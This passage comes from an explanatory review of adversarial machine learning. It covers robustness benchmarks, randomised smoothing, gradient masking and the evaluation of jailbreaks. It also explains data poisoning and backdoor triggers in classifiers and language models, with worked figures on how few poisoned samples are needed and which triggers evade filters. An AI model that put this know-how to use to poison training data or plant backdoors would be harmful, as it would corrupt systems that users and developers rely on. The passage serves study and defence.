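| CIFAR-10, no defence | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, best | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, best | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet figure may be a little too high because it comes from AutoAttack alone, and better-designed attacks have lowered the same defence's scores on the other two datasets by two to three points. Bunzel found no network on the leaderboard newer than 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting.

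The best CIFAR-10 network is only 1.1 points less accurate on unaltered images than the undefended one. This comparison understates the loss of accuracy from the defense, because the defended network is much larger and was trained on the synthetic images as well. Bunzel compared 184 defended networks with ordinary ones, using the same design where possible and a related design for about half of them. The defended networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points and the CIFAR-10 gap hardly changes. One defended ImageNet network was slightly more accurate than its undefended counterpart, so defenses usually reduce accuracy but apparently don't have to.

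Robust accuracy also falls sharply as the perturbation budget grows. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD had a robust accuracy of 47.0% at 8/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255.

Could more computing close the gap? Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss with a formula that, for perfect synthetic images, reduces to

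loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and E the part that remains however large both become. The fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. This extrapolates over many orders of magnitude and assumes that nobody finds a better training method, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

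Part of the shortfall comes from the test itself. Under AutoAttack, the best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without any attack. Three members of Bartoldson's team tried to classify the altered versions of these images and got about 64% right on average. They judged 727 invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed what its label said. In some, the attack had produced a recognisable animal of the wrong species. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5%. Three raters from the team that built the network are a weak basis for a human benchmark, but the invalid images suggest that nobody should expect a score of 100% at this budget.

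### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training gives no proof that a better attack won't succeed. Randomised smoothing does, within limits. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel value of each copy, and has an ordinary classifier label them all. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an L2 size below

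R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter that answer. Here σ is the spread of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the curve to its left. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst case, the classifier that loses correct votes fastest as the image shifts. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and shifting the image shifts the whole cloud. With two labels, the worst-case classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. If 90% of the cloud is on the correct side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the cloud's centre, which is a distance of 0.64 when the standard deviation is 0.5. A shift of 0.64 towards the boundary splits the vote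 evenly, and any smaller shift leaves the correct label with a majority. No other classifier with the same vote loses its majority sooner, so the guarantee holds for all of them. It is also the largest guarantee that can be proved from pA and pB alone.

Because the proof assumes nothing about the classifier, it works for networks of any size. In 2019 exact methods, which determine whether any successful change exists within a budget, could not handle networks with more than about 100,000 units. Smoothing was the only defence with a proof that anyone had made work on full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues reported these results, where certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee at that radius:

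| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 150,528 values, so a change of L2 size 0.5 spread evenly over them alters each by about a third of one brightness level. R would have to be about 6 to cover every L∞ change of 4/255, the budget in the ImageNet row above. The guarantee also doesn't apply to adversarial patches or rotated objects, because these usually change the image by far more than R. Even within R, it ensures only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct.

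Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it from a sample and accepts a small chance that the guarantee is false. Sampling also limits the radius. If σ = 0.5 and all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, a defender who accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk of error can conclude only that pA is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. Using 100,000 copies, all with the same label, would raise the radius to only 1.91, and each copy requires another run of the network.

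Robustness can also be proven for L∞ budgets, but with a loss of accuracy on unaltered images. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network from 2020 with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. Attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. The network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

### Why many defences failed

A defence can defeat PGD without making the model more robust if it leaves the attack no useful gradient to follow, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. Pixels at 0.53 and 0.531 both become 0.5, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't change the pixel. But if an attacker raises the pixel from 0.53 to 0.56, it rounds to 0.6, which more than triples the change. He can find such changes by keeping the rounding when he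 runs the model and ignoring it when he computes the gradient. If the defence relies on random changes, he can average the gradient over many draws. He can also avoid using the defended model's gradients, with a surrogate or an attack that uses only labels.

In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke many recent defences, whose apparent success they traced to masked gradients. Cohen and colleagues cite this work as one reason to seek proofs of robustness. The 2018 attacks also showed that defenders must test with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks, showing that attempting such attacks was not enough. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Tramèr, argue in *Position* (2025) that many evaluations still lack rigour.

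The leaderboard bears this out. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35% there. Others do well against AutoAttack and then lose ground to an attack that suits them better:

| Defence added to an adversarially trained network | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack | Same network without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, largest network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
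| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, second network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| Stable Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

MeanSparse, a defence from 2024, sets a network's internal features to their averages when they differ from them only slightly, which flattens the slope much as rounding does. In all four rows, the addition seemed to make the original network more robust, but under a more suitable attack the network was slightly less robust than before. For the Stable Neural ODE, that attack included examples computed on the original network and transferred to the defended one.

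If a black-box attack, such as one transferred from another model, works better than a white-box attack, masked gradients are probably hindering the white-box attack, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates this comparison as one of several checks before the main test. RobustBench generally excludes defences that behave randomly or run an optimisation for each input, because these often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. It makes an exception for defences with a proof of robustness.

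### Is evaluation harder for language models?

Rando and colleagues argue that the move to language models has made the problem worse. A test of an image classifier has a clear definition of success (a wrong label), a limit on what the attacker can do, and an automated attack that finds more effective inputs than people do. Tests of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse) lack all three.

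Whether an output is harmful is a matter of judgement, which researchers usually leave to another language model. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the content is harmless. A defender can also get a nearly perfect score by filtering outputs with a model similar to the judge, because the filter blocks the outputs the judge would have counted as successful attacks. The strictness of the judging can greatly change an attack's measured success rate, as the strict and generous counts of the 2026 transfer attack on commercial models showed.

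The search for the worst input is also weaker, because gradient methods work poorly on text. According to Rando and colleagues, people writing prompts by hand still found better attacks than automated methods did. A defender who tests only with automated attacks may therefore overestimate a defense, as those who tested with FGSM did. Usefulness is hard to measure too, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. Companies also update commercial models without notice, so a second team may not be able to repeat a test on the same system.

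Rando and colleagues also consider opposing views. Developers report that newer models are harder to attack than their predecessors. Preventing jailbreaks might even be easier than classifying images robustly, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs whatever the context. Companies can also put several safeguards around a model. Rando and colleagues reply that average attacks may be failing more often while the worst ones still succeed, and that outsiders have difficulty testing layers of secret safeguards. They support their argument with case studies but don't measure how far evaluations have deteriorated. They make a good case that progress is hard to verify, which is a weaker claim than the paper's full title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

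### The dispute over small perturbations

Real attackers don't have to stay within a perturbation budget. A spammer can rewrite a whole message, and someone who wants to hide a road sign can cover it with stickers. Critics conclude that years of work on pixel changes of at most 8/255 have addressed a problem few attackers pose. Bartoldson and colleagues add that the L∞ limit doesn't ensure that the altered image stays recognisable, which is its purpose.

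Supporters of the research mostly accept that the budget is artificial. Rando and colleagues describe robustness within it as necessary but not sufficient, an idea they credit to Gilmer and colleagues (2018). An attacker with no budget can still choose a small change, so a model that is vulnerable to small changes is also vulnerable to that attacker. The budget also lets researchers compare defences on equal terms, and they used such budgets to expose masked gradients. Salvatore and colleagues regard the problem as a warm-up for aligning AI systems with human intentions, which may be harder because it also requires good behaviour over an enormous range of inputs.

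Robustness to small changes is necessary only against attackers who can set individual pixels. Someone who uploads a picture to a moderated website can do that, and he has a reason to keep the change small, since he wants people to see the forbidden image and the filter to miss it. Someone with a can of paint at the roadside can't set individual pixels, so a car could be safe from him even if its classifier had no robust accuracy at 8/255.

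The disagreement is therefore about whether progress on small changes carries over to other attacks. Some evidence suggests that it carries over between measures of size. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier against L∞ changes and found that it also resisted fairly large L2 changes. *Auto-ART*, however, reports that testing under several measures exposes failures that testing under one misses. Neither finding extends to stickers or reworded text. For now, testing a defence against small changes is more useful for rejecting it than for approving it.

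## How does poisoned training data change what a model learns?

Poisoned training data can weaken a defence against adversarial examples. Randomised smoothing still guarantees that small changes to an input can't alter its label, but the guarantee applies to a worse classifier. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020), poisoning moved the boundary of a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier much closer to the images of one class. Fooling the classifier then took an average L2 change of 0.13, compared with 1.75 after training on clean data.

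An attacker can poison training data without planting a backdoor trigger. The attacker may want the model to perform badly for all users, to misclassify one particular input, or to learn something different about a single subject.

### A problem inside a problem

A poisoner can't set the model's parameters himself. He chooses some of the data, and the developer's training run then sets the parameters. If D is the clean data and P the poison, his problem is

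choose P to minimise A(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L(θ, D ∪ P)

L is the developer's training loss, and A is the attacker's loss, which is low when the finished model does what the attacker wants. Researchers call this a bilevel problem because one minimisation sits inside the other. Adversarial training also nests two problems, but its inner problem is a search for a change to a single image, while the inner problem here is a whole training run.

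The attacker would have to train a model from scratch to evaluate one candidate set of poisoned samples exactly. Improving the set with gradients requires knowing how the trained parameters θ* change when a poisoned sample changes. That depends on the curvature of the training loss, which is described by the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per parameter. For a network with ten million parameters, the matrix has 100 trillion entries. A deep network also has no single θ*, because training from different random starts produces different parameters.

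Attackers therefore approximate the inner problem of how training responds to the poison. For some simple models, a formula gives the change in the solution. For a deep network, the attacker can simulate a few training steps, backpropagate through them to the poisoned samples, adjust the samples, and repeat from slightly later in training, as *MetaPoison* (2020) does. The attack on randomised smoothing had an even harder inner problem, because the developer was training on adversarial examples. The attack recomputed those examples after each step instead of solving for the worst case, and this approximation was good enough to weaken the defence. An attacker can also skip the inner problem and give the poison a property that should have the desired effect on training.

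### A filter that learns two averages

In a very simple filter, the attacker can solve both levels by hand. The filter gives every item a score. It learns from 1,000 benign items with a mean score of 2 and 1,000 malicious items with a mean of 8, puts its threshold midway between the means, at 5, and accepts anything below it. An attacker wants it to accept an item that scores 6. He has to raise the threshold above 6, which means raising the benign mean above 4. If he adds k points of value 20 labelled "benign", he needs

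(1,000 × 2 + 20k) / (1,000 + k) > 4

so 16k must exceed 2,000, and k must exceed 125. If the company has ten times as much clean data in each class, he needs more than 1,250. The poison rate is 5.9% in both cases, while the poison count grows with the clean data.

The number of poisoned points the attacker needs also depends on how extreme their values can be. He would need 11 points with values of 200, but 334 if values were limited to 10. His best choice is therefore the most extreme value the filter accepts, though that value is also the easiest to spot.

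The number of poisoned items needed grows in proportion to the number of clean ones because the filter takes an average, so each clean item weakens the poison's effect. Other models may not behave this way. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that, in fine-tuning tests with a trigger, adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones sometimes strengthened the planted behaviour.

### Flipping labels

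Some attackers can't invent data but can change the labels on existing data, for instance by reporting spam as legitimate mail. Suppose an attacker relabels k malicious items in the filter above as benign, and their average score is 8. The malicious mean stays at 8, and the condition becomes (2,000 + 8k)/(1,000 + k) > 4, so the attacker has to flip more than 500 labels, which is half the malicious class.

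A false label changes a model trained by gradient descent more than a correct one does. In the spam filter described earlier, the slope for a word's weight is (p − y)x. If the filter gives a spam message a 98% probability of being spam, the correct label moves each weight by 0.02 times the step size, while the false label moves it by 0.98 times the step size, 49 times as far. The false label's effect shrinks as the filter learns to predict that label. Samples that move the weights this much also have a high loss, which a defender can use to look for mislabeled samples.

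### The attack on support vector machines

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) gave a malicious training point both a false label and a calculated position. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, but allows some points inside the gap or on the wrong side, with a penalty. Only those points and the ones on the edge of the gap determine the boundary.

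This makes the two-level problem manageable. If an attacker moves one point slightly, and no other point joins or leaves the group that determines the boundary, a formula gives the boundary's new position. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes the procedure:

1. Copy a point from the class under attack and give it the other label.
2. Compute how the classifier's error on separate validation data changes as the copy moves.
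3. Move the copy a small, fixed distance in the direction that raises the error.
4. Retrain, starting from the previous solution.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the error hardly changes.

The result depends on where the copy starts. If the copy moves into the region where points have no influence on the boundary, the slope becomes zero and the search stops. The error also has many separate peaks, so the procedure finds a good position but not necessarily the best one.

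According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single added sample raised the error on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%. The attacker had to know the learning algorithm and all the training data. A support vector machine caps the weight of any one point, so a single sample should matter less in a larger dataset.

### How performance falls as the poison rate rises

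In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how much general harm a given share of bad data does. They pretrained language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with chat-like exchanges. The answers in these exchanges were either random characters or French translations of English documents. The exchanges also contained a fixed trigger, but Halder and colleagues based their law for general harm only on performance on clean text.

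Their measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. If Δ is the relative rise in perplexity compared with a matching model trained on clean data, and r is the poison rate, the results roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C · rᵃ

The exponent a was not a whole number and drifted during training. At the end of the planned training schedule, both a and C were higher for larger models.

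A smooth model would give a = 2. Take a model with one parameter θ, a clean loss of ½θ² and a loss on the poison of ½(θ − 3)². Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − r) · ½θ² + r · ½(θ − 3)²

which gives θ = 3r. The parameter moves in proportion to the poison rate, but the clean loss is flat at its minimum and rises only by ½(3r)² = 4.5r². At a poison rate of 10% the rise is 0.045, and at 1% it is a hundred times smaller. Halder and colleagues prove the same for any number of parameters, provided that the losses are smooth and the clean loss curves upwards in every direction around its minimum.

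They trace the fractional exponent to information that occurs only in rare, extreme examples. Suppose a learner limits the influence of anything beyond a cut-off τ. A higher cut-off preserves more of the rare clean information, so the error from losing it shrinks as τ^(−β), but the poison's influence grows as r·τ^γ. The two terms are equal at τ = r^(−1/(β+γ)), where each is r^(β/(β+γ)). Since the loss rises with the square of the error, the exponent is a = 2β/(β + γ). If β and γ are equal, a is 1, and removing 90% of the poison removes 90% of the harm, compared with 99% in the smooth model.

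In a simplified regression model with an exact solution, the exponent relating harm to the amount of poison also depended on the amount of data per parameter. For one kind of rare data, the exponent was 1 when clean data was ample and 0.5 when the numbers of parameters and samples grew together. With an exponent of 0.5, cutting the poison tenfold reduces the harm by a factor of only 3.2.

The link to language models is less well supported than the mathematics. Nobody sets such a cut-off in pretraining, but Halder and colleagues hypothesize that limited training time acts as one, because training ends before the model has fully learned the slowest directions. They measured the curvature directly in only one model, which had 168 million parameters. A sum of a linear and a quadratic term can also look like a fractional power over a limited range. Their poison rates were higher than those in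 studies of targeted attacks, and they warn that the law may not hold at very low rates. The law is therefore more useful for estimating the effect of a lot of junk data than of a few planted documents.

### One chosen error, with correct labels

An attacker who wants one specific error would rather leave the model's general performance alone, so that nobody notices. In 2018 Shafahi and colleagues introduced feature collision, a form of clean-label poisoning that does this. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to label one particular photograph t, which shows a fish, as a dog. The layers before the last turn any image x into a list of features f(x), and the last layer classifies those features. He takes a photograph b of a dog and looks for an image x that solves

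minimise ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term makes the network represent x like the fish, and the second keeps x looking like the dog. A human checker will correctly label x "dog". Such an image can exist because many tiny pixel changes add up, which is also why adversarial examples exist.

A training step on the poisoned image x with the label "dog" changes the last layer in the same way as a step on the fish itself with that label. Suppose the fish has a score of −2 for "dog", which is a probability of 12%. If the squares of its features add up to 10 and the step size is 0.1, one step on x raises the score by 0.1 × 0.88 × 10 = 0.88, to about −1.1. Two more steps raise it to −0.4 and then to 0.2, and the classifier now labels the fish a dog. Training on clean data can counteract these steps, so the attacker may need more than one poisoned image.

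The attacker doesn't need to control any labels or alter the fish photograph when the model is in use. But he has to choose the photograph in advance and know the features, or at least similar ones. The method suits a victim who downloads a public network and retrains only its last layer. If the victim retrains the whole network, the earlier layers can learn to tell x and t apart again.

*MetaPoison* tested poison on full training runs of 72 small image classifiers at each of three poisoning levels (0%, 0.5% and 5%). It recorded a loss that is negative when the attack succeeds. Without poison, the loss was positive in every run and rose to about 12. At 5%, it ended below zero in every run. At 0.5%, it hovered around zero and varied a lot between runs, so the attack would succeed on some models and fail on others. Training converged equally fast at all three levels, so a developer could not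 have detected the poison from training speed alone.

### Medical misinformation

Poisoned text can change which claims a language model repeats. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues simulated such an attack by adding AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a public dataset for training language models. NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the study, reports that misinformation making up 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of harmful answers. The most widely used open benchmarks did not show which models had learned from it.

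The rise was fairly small, at 4.8% on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. But less than 0.001% may be enough. Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* quotes a report in Ars Technica that the study found no lower limit.

Poison that makes up 0.001% of a dataset can be a much larger share of the text on the topic it targets, because most of the dataset is about other things. If passages about one treatment make up 0.01% of the dataset, poisoning at 0.001% adds one false passage about it for every ten genuine ones. A change in what the model learns about a single treatment would barely affect its score on a benchmark with questions from all over medicine.

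Alber and colleagues also built a screen that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers. Its F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms, was 85.7%, so roughly one in five of the answers it flagged must have been harmless. The screen checks the model's answers, so a hospital could use it without access to the training data.

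*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that prompt injection is often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for systems that retrieve documents or act as agents. Poisoning may therefore not be the main danger for a hospital. An attacker who can plant a false instruction in a document that the system will read doesn't have to wait for a new model to be trained on poisoned data.

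### Nightshade

Artists have used poisoning to discourage companies from training image generators on their work without permission. They can ask companies not to collect it, but companies don't have to comply. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that makes pictures harmful to train on, and reports that people downloaded it 250,000 times in its first five days.

Nightshade attacks one concept at a time, such as "dog", and pushes the generator towards an unrelated one, such as "cat". Its method resembles feature collision. It uses an open image generator to make typical pictures of cats, then alters photographs of dogs until the generator's feature extractor represents them like those cats. It limits the visible changes so that the photographs still look like dogs, and their captions still mention dogs. A generator that trains on enough of these pairs learns to produce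 cats when a user asks for a dog. Ordinary photographs and captions vary so much that their effects on training partly cancel, whereas Nightshade's pictures all push the generator in the same direction.

Shan and colleagues first tried plain mislabelling, pairing pictures of cats with captions about dogs. They counted an attempt as successful when an image classifier assigned the generated picture to a concept other than the one requested. For a model trained from scratch, 500 mislabelled pictures per concept gave a success rate of 77%, and 1,000 gave 92%. With Nightshade, 50 pictures gave 70% to 80%, and 200 gave more than 84%. When the attacker used a different model from the one under attack to compute the pictures, 200 still gave at least 72%.

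Such small numbers can work because even in a huge dataset, few of the pictures show any one thing. In a set of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of concepts appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the captions. The numbers are also small because Shan and colleagues updated existing generators with only 100,000 new images. A concept that appeared in 0.1% of them would have about 100 clean images, so 100 poisoned ones would match that number. When they trained a model from scratch on a million images, the number of poisoned pictures needed for 90% success grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures of related concepts, as in the two-average filter, and was about 2% of it. The 600-million-image set has about 624,000 images related to "dragon". If the same ratio held at that scale, which is far beyond what they tested, an attack on a model trained from scratch on the whole set would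 need about 12,500 poisoned pictures.

The damage spreads to related concepts. Poisoning "dog" also spoiled "puppy" and "husky", so a company can't avoid the problem by rewording its users' requests. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in one generator with 100 pictures each, the generator's output got worse even for unrelated requests. The update contained 25,000 poisoned pictures and 100,000 clean ones, so about a fifth of the data was poisoned. Shan and colleagues cite a similar share for older attacks that degrade classifiers in general.

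They also tested countermeasures, using 300 poisoned pictures per concept. The detection rates below are for methods that search for poison, when those methods also wrongly flag 10% of clean images.

| Countermeasure | Poison detected | Fall in attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Remove images with unusually high training loss | 47% | Under 5% |
| Remove images that don't match their captions | 47% | Under 4% |
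| Remove images with unusual gradients | Under 32% | Not reported |
| Replace every caption with a machine-written one | Does not search for poison | Under 6% |

Checking captions against pictures caught 89% of the plainly mislabelled pictures, but the model used for the check still identifies most Nightshade pictures as dogs. Captioning software also labels them "dog". More training on clean data helped only slowly. The attack still succeeded 84% of the time after the model had trained on 500 poisoned pictures and another 200,000 clean ones.

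Shan and colleagues, who invented Nightshade, ran all these tests themselves and used general-purpose countermeasures. A company can download Nightshade, alter any number of its own pictures, and train a detector on the results. Shan and colleagues concede that a matching model trained this way might work better. Detection alone would still suit many artists, since a company that discards the picture has done what they asked. A method that removed the alteration would be a bigger problem for them, because the company could then train on the picture. Shan and colleagues did not test such a method.

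## How does a backdoor trigger work?

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears, whereas Nightshade changes what an image generator draws for everyone who asks for a dog. To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs access to the training data or the model, and usually adds training samples that pair the trigger with the desired behaviour. Activating it later may take only an ordinary input containing the trigger.

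### BadNets and the poisoned face recogniser

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with hiding the first Trojan in a neural network in 2013, but the best-known early experiments are in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network. The customer specifies the network's design and tests the result on images kept back from the trainer. A dishonest trainer therefore can't attach a second network to detect the trigger, and has to make the customer's network detect it as well as classify images.

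Gu and colleagues copied some of the MNIST training digits, added a bright pixel or a small pattern to the bottom right corner of each copy, and changed the labels. In one version, they labeled each triggered digit as the next one up, so a triggered 3 became a 4. The trained network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of triggered digits. Its average error on ordinary digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained on clean data. The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training data, or more than 6,000 images.

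Gu and colleagues also poisoned a detector trained on 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs. As triggers, they used a yellow square, an image of a bomb and an image of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The detector classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for a clean detector. But with the bomb trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer who checked each class separately might have noticed.

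The trainer in these experiments controls everything. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), a different team from the one behind HopSkipJump, studied a much weaker attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. This attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can only add samples, as a dishonest employee on a data-collection team might. The target was a face recogniser trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, and the goal was to make it mistake anyone with the trigger for one chosen person. They counted an attack as successful only if the recogniser was more than 85% confident.

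| Trigger | Poisoned samples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One particular face, with slight noise | 5 | 100% |
| Medium-sized glasses pasted onto any face | 57 | About 90% |
| Random pattern blended into the whole picture | 115 | 97.4% |
| Large black-framed glasses, faint in training and solid in use | 57 | 7.3% |

Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed close to the unpoisoned model's 97.8%. The choice of trigger also matters a lot. Purple sunglasses (last row), prepared in the same way, reached over 90% attack success with 57 samples, perhaps because they cover more of the face.

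The trigger can be fainter in training than in use, which helps to hide it from anyone inspecting the data. To blend a pattern k into a picture x, the attacker computes αk + (1 − α)x, where α sets the pattern's strength. With 115 poisoned training samples at α = 0.2, the attack succeeded 53.7% of the time when the pattern in use was also at α = 0.2, and 97.4% of the time when it was at α = 0.5.

The dataset averages about 470 images per person, so 57 poisoned samples would be roughly a tenth of the pictures under the target's name. Their share of the full 600,000, less than 0.01%, understates how much poisoning the attack needs.

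Real glasses worked less consistently. Five volunteers wore them in front of a camera, and the poisoned data had to include real photographs as well as edited ones. With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned pictures were enough for the attack to succeed every time with two volunteers, but the success rate for the other three stayed below 100% even with 200.

### Why a few samples can be enough

A simplified spam filter shows why even a large amount of clean data may not protect a model. The filter gives a certain kind of spam a score of +4 and blocks anything above 0. The attacker picks a trigger word that never occurs in clean mail, so clean mail leaves its weight at 0. He then submits spam of this kind that contains the word and is labeled "legitimate". To let such spam through, training has to lower the word's weight to −4 or below.

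Assume that training handles one message at a time with a learning rate (step size) of 0.1, and that all the other weights stay fixed. Each poisoned message then lowers the trigger's weight by 0.1 × p, where p is the probability of spam that the filter currently gives it. The first message has a score of 4, so p is 0.98 and the weight falls by 0.098. By the time the score is near 0, p is one half and each message lowers the weight by only 0.05. Since 1/p = 1 + e^(−s) at a score of s, the number of messages needed to bring the score from 4 to 0 is about

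(1/0.1) × ∫₀⁴ (1 + e^(−s)) ds = 10 × (5 − e^(−4)) ≈ 50

A training step changes a word's weight only if the message contains that word, so clean messages don't change the trigger's weight. Fifty poisoned messages are therefore enough to plant the backdoor among 10,000 clean ones, where they are 0.5% of the data, or among ten million, where they are 0.0005%. In the filter that learned two averages, by contrast, every clean item diluted the poison.

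The result of this illustration depends on its assumptions. If training went through the data ten times, only about five different poisoned messages would be needed, because each would be used ten times. Many training methods also shrink all weights slightly at every step, so each step on clean mail would reduce the trigger's weight. If each step used the average over the whole dataset, and training stopped after a fixed number of steps, the result would again depend on the poison's share of the data.

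The most important assumption is that the trigger never occurs in clean mail. If 1,000 correctly labelled spam messages of the same kind also contained the word, they would push its weight up while the poisoned messages pushed it down. At a score of 0, each message has an equal effect, so the attacker would need more than 1,000 poisoned messages to push the score below 0. An attacker with few samples therefore has good reason to choose a rare trigger.

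### Kinds of trigger

It is easy to teach a model a rare trigger, but someone then has to get that trigger into the input. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers triggers from 65 papers. These triggers range from fixed strings of characters to sentence structures and whole topics. The likelihoods in the table are rough judgements, except where the text below gives measurements.

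| Trigger | Who or what supplies it | Accidental activation |
|---|---|---|
| Rare string of characters | The attacker, or someone who passes on his text | Very unlikely |
| Ordinary word or phrase | The attacker, an unsuspecting user or the model itself | Depends on how common it is |
| Visual pattern or object | Someone who edits the picture or stands in front of the camera | Very unlikely for a random pattern, possible for a common object |
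| Writing style or sentence structure | The attacker, by rewriting a text, or anyone who writes that way | Likely if the style is common |
| Name or topic | Any user who mentions it | Frequent, and often what the attacker wants |
| Date, length or stage of a conversation | The circumstances | Certain once the condition holds |

*The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counted how often candidate single-word triggers occur in three collections of chat data. "Explain" appeared in about 5% of exchanges, and the rarest words tested appeared in fewer than one in 10,000. An attacker can also reduce accidental activations by requiring several words together. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), one-word triggers activated a backdoor on about 1% of ordinary queries and five-word combinations on 0.1%, while the attack success rate stayed above 94%. In a service with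 a million daily queries, even 0.1% would mean a thousand accidental activations a day, any of which might expose the backdoor.

Accidental activation is less of a problem for an attacker who wants to affect many people. If a model praises a politician whenever a user mentions his name, users supply the trigger themselves and the attacker doesn't need to interact with the model again. A date works in a similar way, although a language model has to learn the date from the text it receives. Zhang and colleagues put the trigger in the model's own earlier answer, where a filter that checks only the user's messages won't find it. A harmless question leads the model to use a certain word, which then activates the backdoor later in the conversation.

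An attacker can plant almost any phrase as a trigger, whereas he has to search a normally trained model for a universal adversarial trigger.

### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers need at least three measurements to establish that a model has a working backdoor:

- The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears.
- Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right, compared with the same model trained without poison.
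- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs containing something similar to the trigger on which the model still behaves normally.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes models that correctly answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" even when the user suggests a wrong answer. When a certain phrase precedes the question, a poisoned model instead agrees with the user, so it answers Quito if the user suggests Quito. A working backdoor has an attack success rate near 100% and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 88%. A model that always agreed with the user would have the same attack success rate, but its clean accuracy would be lower. Near-trigger accuracy would distinguish a model that reacts only to the trigger phrase from one that reacts to any odd phrase in the same position.

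The attack success rate can depend heavily on how researchers count successes. Zhang and colleagues report rates between 84% and 100%, but they count only conversations in which the model had produced the trigger word, which happened in 22% to 65% of attempts. At the low end of both ranges, the attack would succeed in about one attempt in five. A trigger can also cause errors without any backdoor. Gu and colleagues found that a yellow square lowered the accuracy of a sign detector with no backdoor from 90% to 82%, presumably because the square covers part of the sign. A detector backdoored to give triggered signs random wrong labels had 1.3% accuracy on the same images, so the backdoor accounts for most, but not all, of the drop.

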